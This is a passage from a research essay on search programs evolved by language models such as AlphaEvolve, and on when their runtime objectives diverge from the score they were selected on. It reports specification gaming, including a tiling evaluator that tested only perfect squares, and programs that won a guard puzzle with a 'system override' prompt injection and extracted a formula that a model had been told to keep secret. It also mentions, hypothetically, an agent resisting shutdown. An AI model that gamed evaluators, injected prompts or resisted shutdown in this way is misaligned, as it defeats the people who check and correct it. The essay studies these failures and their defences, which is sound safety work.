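A set of constructive rules carried over to the new problems. One printed scheduling program chooses the operation that would finish earliest but counts setup time twice, a small variation on a classic rule. Because the template was constructive, the study could not have found that breadth favors runtime search.

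MoH, from *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), evolves the outer loop itself. A language model writes procedures for improving rules, and the system keeps the procedure that produces the best rules across several tasks. That procedure can be reused on a new task, but it searches over programs during design, so it still needs several rounds before there is a program to run. Shi and colleagues argue that a single rule usually struggles to adapt across different tasks.

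None of these studies showed that a runtime search also worked on a new problem. The closest is AlphaEvolve's experiment on placing points, but it did not test the shared search on new cases.

### When a program's objective differs from its score

A program that searches at runtime may pursue an objective that differs from the fitness measure used to select it, because selection depends only on how well the program scores on the tested instances. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm that itself performs optimization a "mesa-optimizer" and discuss what makes training likely to produce one.

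The program that AlphaEvolve evolved for the Ramsey number R(3, 13) shows how the two can differ. The goal is the largest possible graph with no triangle and no group of 13 vertices without connections among them. According to Nagda and colleagues, the program starts from a graph with a circular pattern and adds one vertex at a time. It tries several ways of connecting the new vertex, gives each a short burst of simulated annealing, and continues with the most promising. While annealing, it minimizes

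a × (number of triangles) + b × (number of unconnected groups of 13).

If triangles start to dominate, it raises the weight a.

This sum doesn't measure the size of the graph, and it can rank the same two graphs differently when its weights change. Suppose one graph has one triangle and no unconnected groups, and another has three unconnected groups and no triangles. With both weights at 1, the first graph is better, at 1 against 3. If a, the weight on triangles, rises to 5, the second is better, at 3 against 5. Neither graph proves anything about R(3, 13), because each contains a forbidden pattern.

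The mismatch is harmless here because, as long as both weights are positive, the sum is zero only for a valid graph. The evaluator also checks the graph without using the program's weights. But if the weight a were zero, a graph with every pair of vertices connected would have a sum of zero even though it contains many triangles, and an evaluator that relied on the program's sum would accept it. Nagda and colleagues also found that the evolved programs often approximate their pattern counts to save time, which adds another possible difference between what the program minimizes and what people want.

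Programs can also score well without doing what the prompt asked. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy construction uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 70 for n = 36, but the best uses 45.

The prompt specified a construction that worked for every n, while the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tilings for perfect squares, but one such program gave inconsistent results when the researchers tested it on other sizes. A program that worked only on perfect squares could score as well as a general one.

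### Exploited evaluators

An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing even on the instances it tests. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when they built cheap language models into two evaluators.

One task was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about the first door. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

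AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the models often misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs manipulated the models instead of solving the puzzle. The final program earned the full $110 every time by telling each guard that a system override had suspended its personality and that it must now tell the truth.

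In the other experiment, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to learn its value at a point or to put a simple question to a cheap model that had been given the function. The model had instructions never to reveal the function, but some questions led it to repeat the formula in its answer. The best programs became those that got the formula this way fastest. Restricting the model's answers to "yes" or "no" stopped the leak, but many of its answers were still wrong.

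As with the cache policy that exploited its simulator, it was the evolution loop that found these exploits.

### Searching and acting

The R(3, 13) program tries many graphs, but it can only return them. It doesn't observe the effects of its output, and its runtime objective concerns triangles and unconnected vertices. Even if it minimized the wrong sum extremely well, it would just produce a useless graph.

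An agent chooses actions, observes what happens and chooses again. If it searches, its candidates are plans and its objective depends on their consequences. A wrong objective is more serious here than in a search over graphs, because the agent may find plans that score well by causing effects nobody wanted. Resisting shutdown could help such a plan succeed, but it isn't an option when the candidates are graphs.

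Searching and acting can occur separately. AlphaEvolve's scoring function for Google's data centers affects real machines all day without comparing alternative plans. The program in the guard puzzle asks questions and responds to the answers by a fixed procedure. A route planner is an intermediate case because it searches over plans for vehicles, but people usually carry them out. Judging the risk requires knowing both whether a program searches and what its outputs can affect.

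### Keeping tasks narrow

If varied tasks favor programs that search, restricting the tasks should make such programs less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting tasks for AI systems in general. Instead of training one general-purpose system, developers could build many separate services that together offer the same abilities.

The best argument for the proposal is that fixed rules can fully solve some narrow tasks. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules. There is also some practical support from bin packing, where a rule with two thresholds matched evolved programs on the distributions it suited, and thousands of narrow rules in InstSpecHH did much better than one general rule. So dividing a task into narrow parts doesn't always reduce performance, although the design can take far more resources.

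Hard tasks can favor search even when they have narrow rules, because their instances may still be diverse. Chess is a single game with fixed rules, but Hubinger and colleagues say that it may be impossible to play well without something like a tree search. They attribute this to the huge variety of positions.

The Ramsey experiments are narrower still, because each run concerned a single pair of numbers and had no varied instances. Even so, the evolved programs used randomized search in 33 of the 35 cases that Nagda and colleagues list. This is weak evidence about selection, since the experiment was designed to evolve search algorithms, but it shows that a narrow task doesn't prevent a program from searching.

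Restriction is therefore most useful where a good fixed rule exists, but for hard optimization problems, often nobody knows such a rule. On those problems, the evaluator's other settings may matter more. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage embedded search and a penalty on program length to encourage it. Favoring short programs for readability could therefore make search more common.

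They also suggest writing the search by hand and having the learned part supply only the objective. This leaves less reason for another search to develop inside the learned part, but it means that nobody wrote the objective. A template for program evolution, such as the guided local search that Ke and colleagues used, can fix both the search and the objective.

### Practical limits on evolved search programs

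A **runtime budget** limits how many candidates a program can compare. If a search makes independent tries, reducing its limit from 100 seconds to one allows a hundredth as many tries, which removes about 6.6 bits of optimization. This also worsens the answers on hard instances, which are often the reason for using a search. A budget does not correct errors in the runtime objective.

Restricting a program's output helps more when separate code can check that output. A program that can return only a graph has few ways to cause harm, and the evaluator can search the graph for every forbidden pattern. The yes-or-no limit in the function-guessing game worked similarly, by closing the channel through which the formula had leaked. Programs that must send messages or change other software are harder to restrict because their useful and harmful outputs may look alike.

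Held-out instances can show that a program works only where it was tested. A few grid sizes that were not perfect squares would have exposed this flaw in the tiling programs. But new instances don't help if the same faulty evaluator scores them. More rounds of the guard puzzle with the same models as guards would have given the override message another perfect score. Detecting that exploit automatically would require different guards, such as a stronger model or ordinary code that follows the puzzle's rules.

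**Reading the code** can reveal what a program compares while it runs. This is an advantage over neural networks. Hubinger and colleagues note that it would be hard to tell whether a neural network is optimizing anything. In the guard puzzle, the language model proposed in its notes to replace the logical question with a form of prompt injection, which is text that overrides a model's instructions. Anyone who read those notes would have known what the program was doing.

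Reading can also find mistakes that selection missed. One of the four routing programs that MECo kept in its first run ends a route early if the distance driven so far plus the next leg exceeds

(route limit) × (share of the budget remaining).

If that share means what its name suggests, the product is the distance the vehicle may still drive, so the program double-counts the distance already driven. With a limit of 3, a vehicle that has driven 1.4 would turn back instead of visiting a customer 0.3 away, even though it could still drive 1.6. The program still scored well enough for the system to keep it.

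Larger programs are harder to check in this way. Nagda and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 to summarize their programs, then checked the summaries against the code. A program's behavior may also be hard to see in its formulas. For example, the FunSearch packing rule has a threshold of about 20 that appears nowhere in its code. If a program uses a trained network or a language model to compare candidates, the code shows where the comparison happens but not which qualities it favors.
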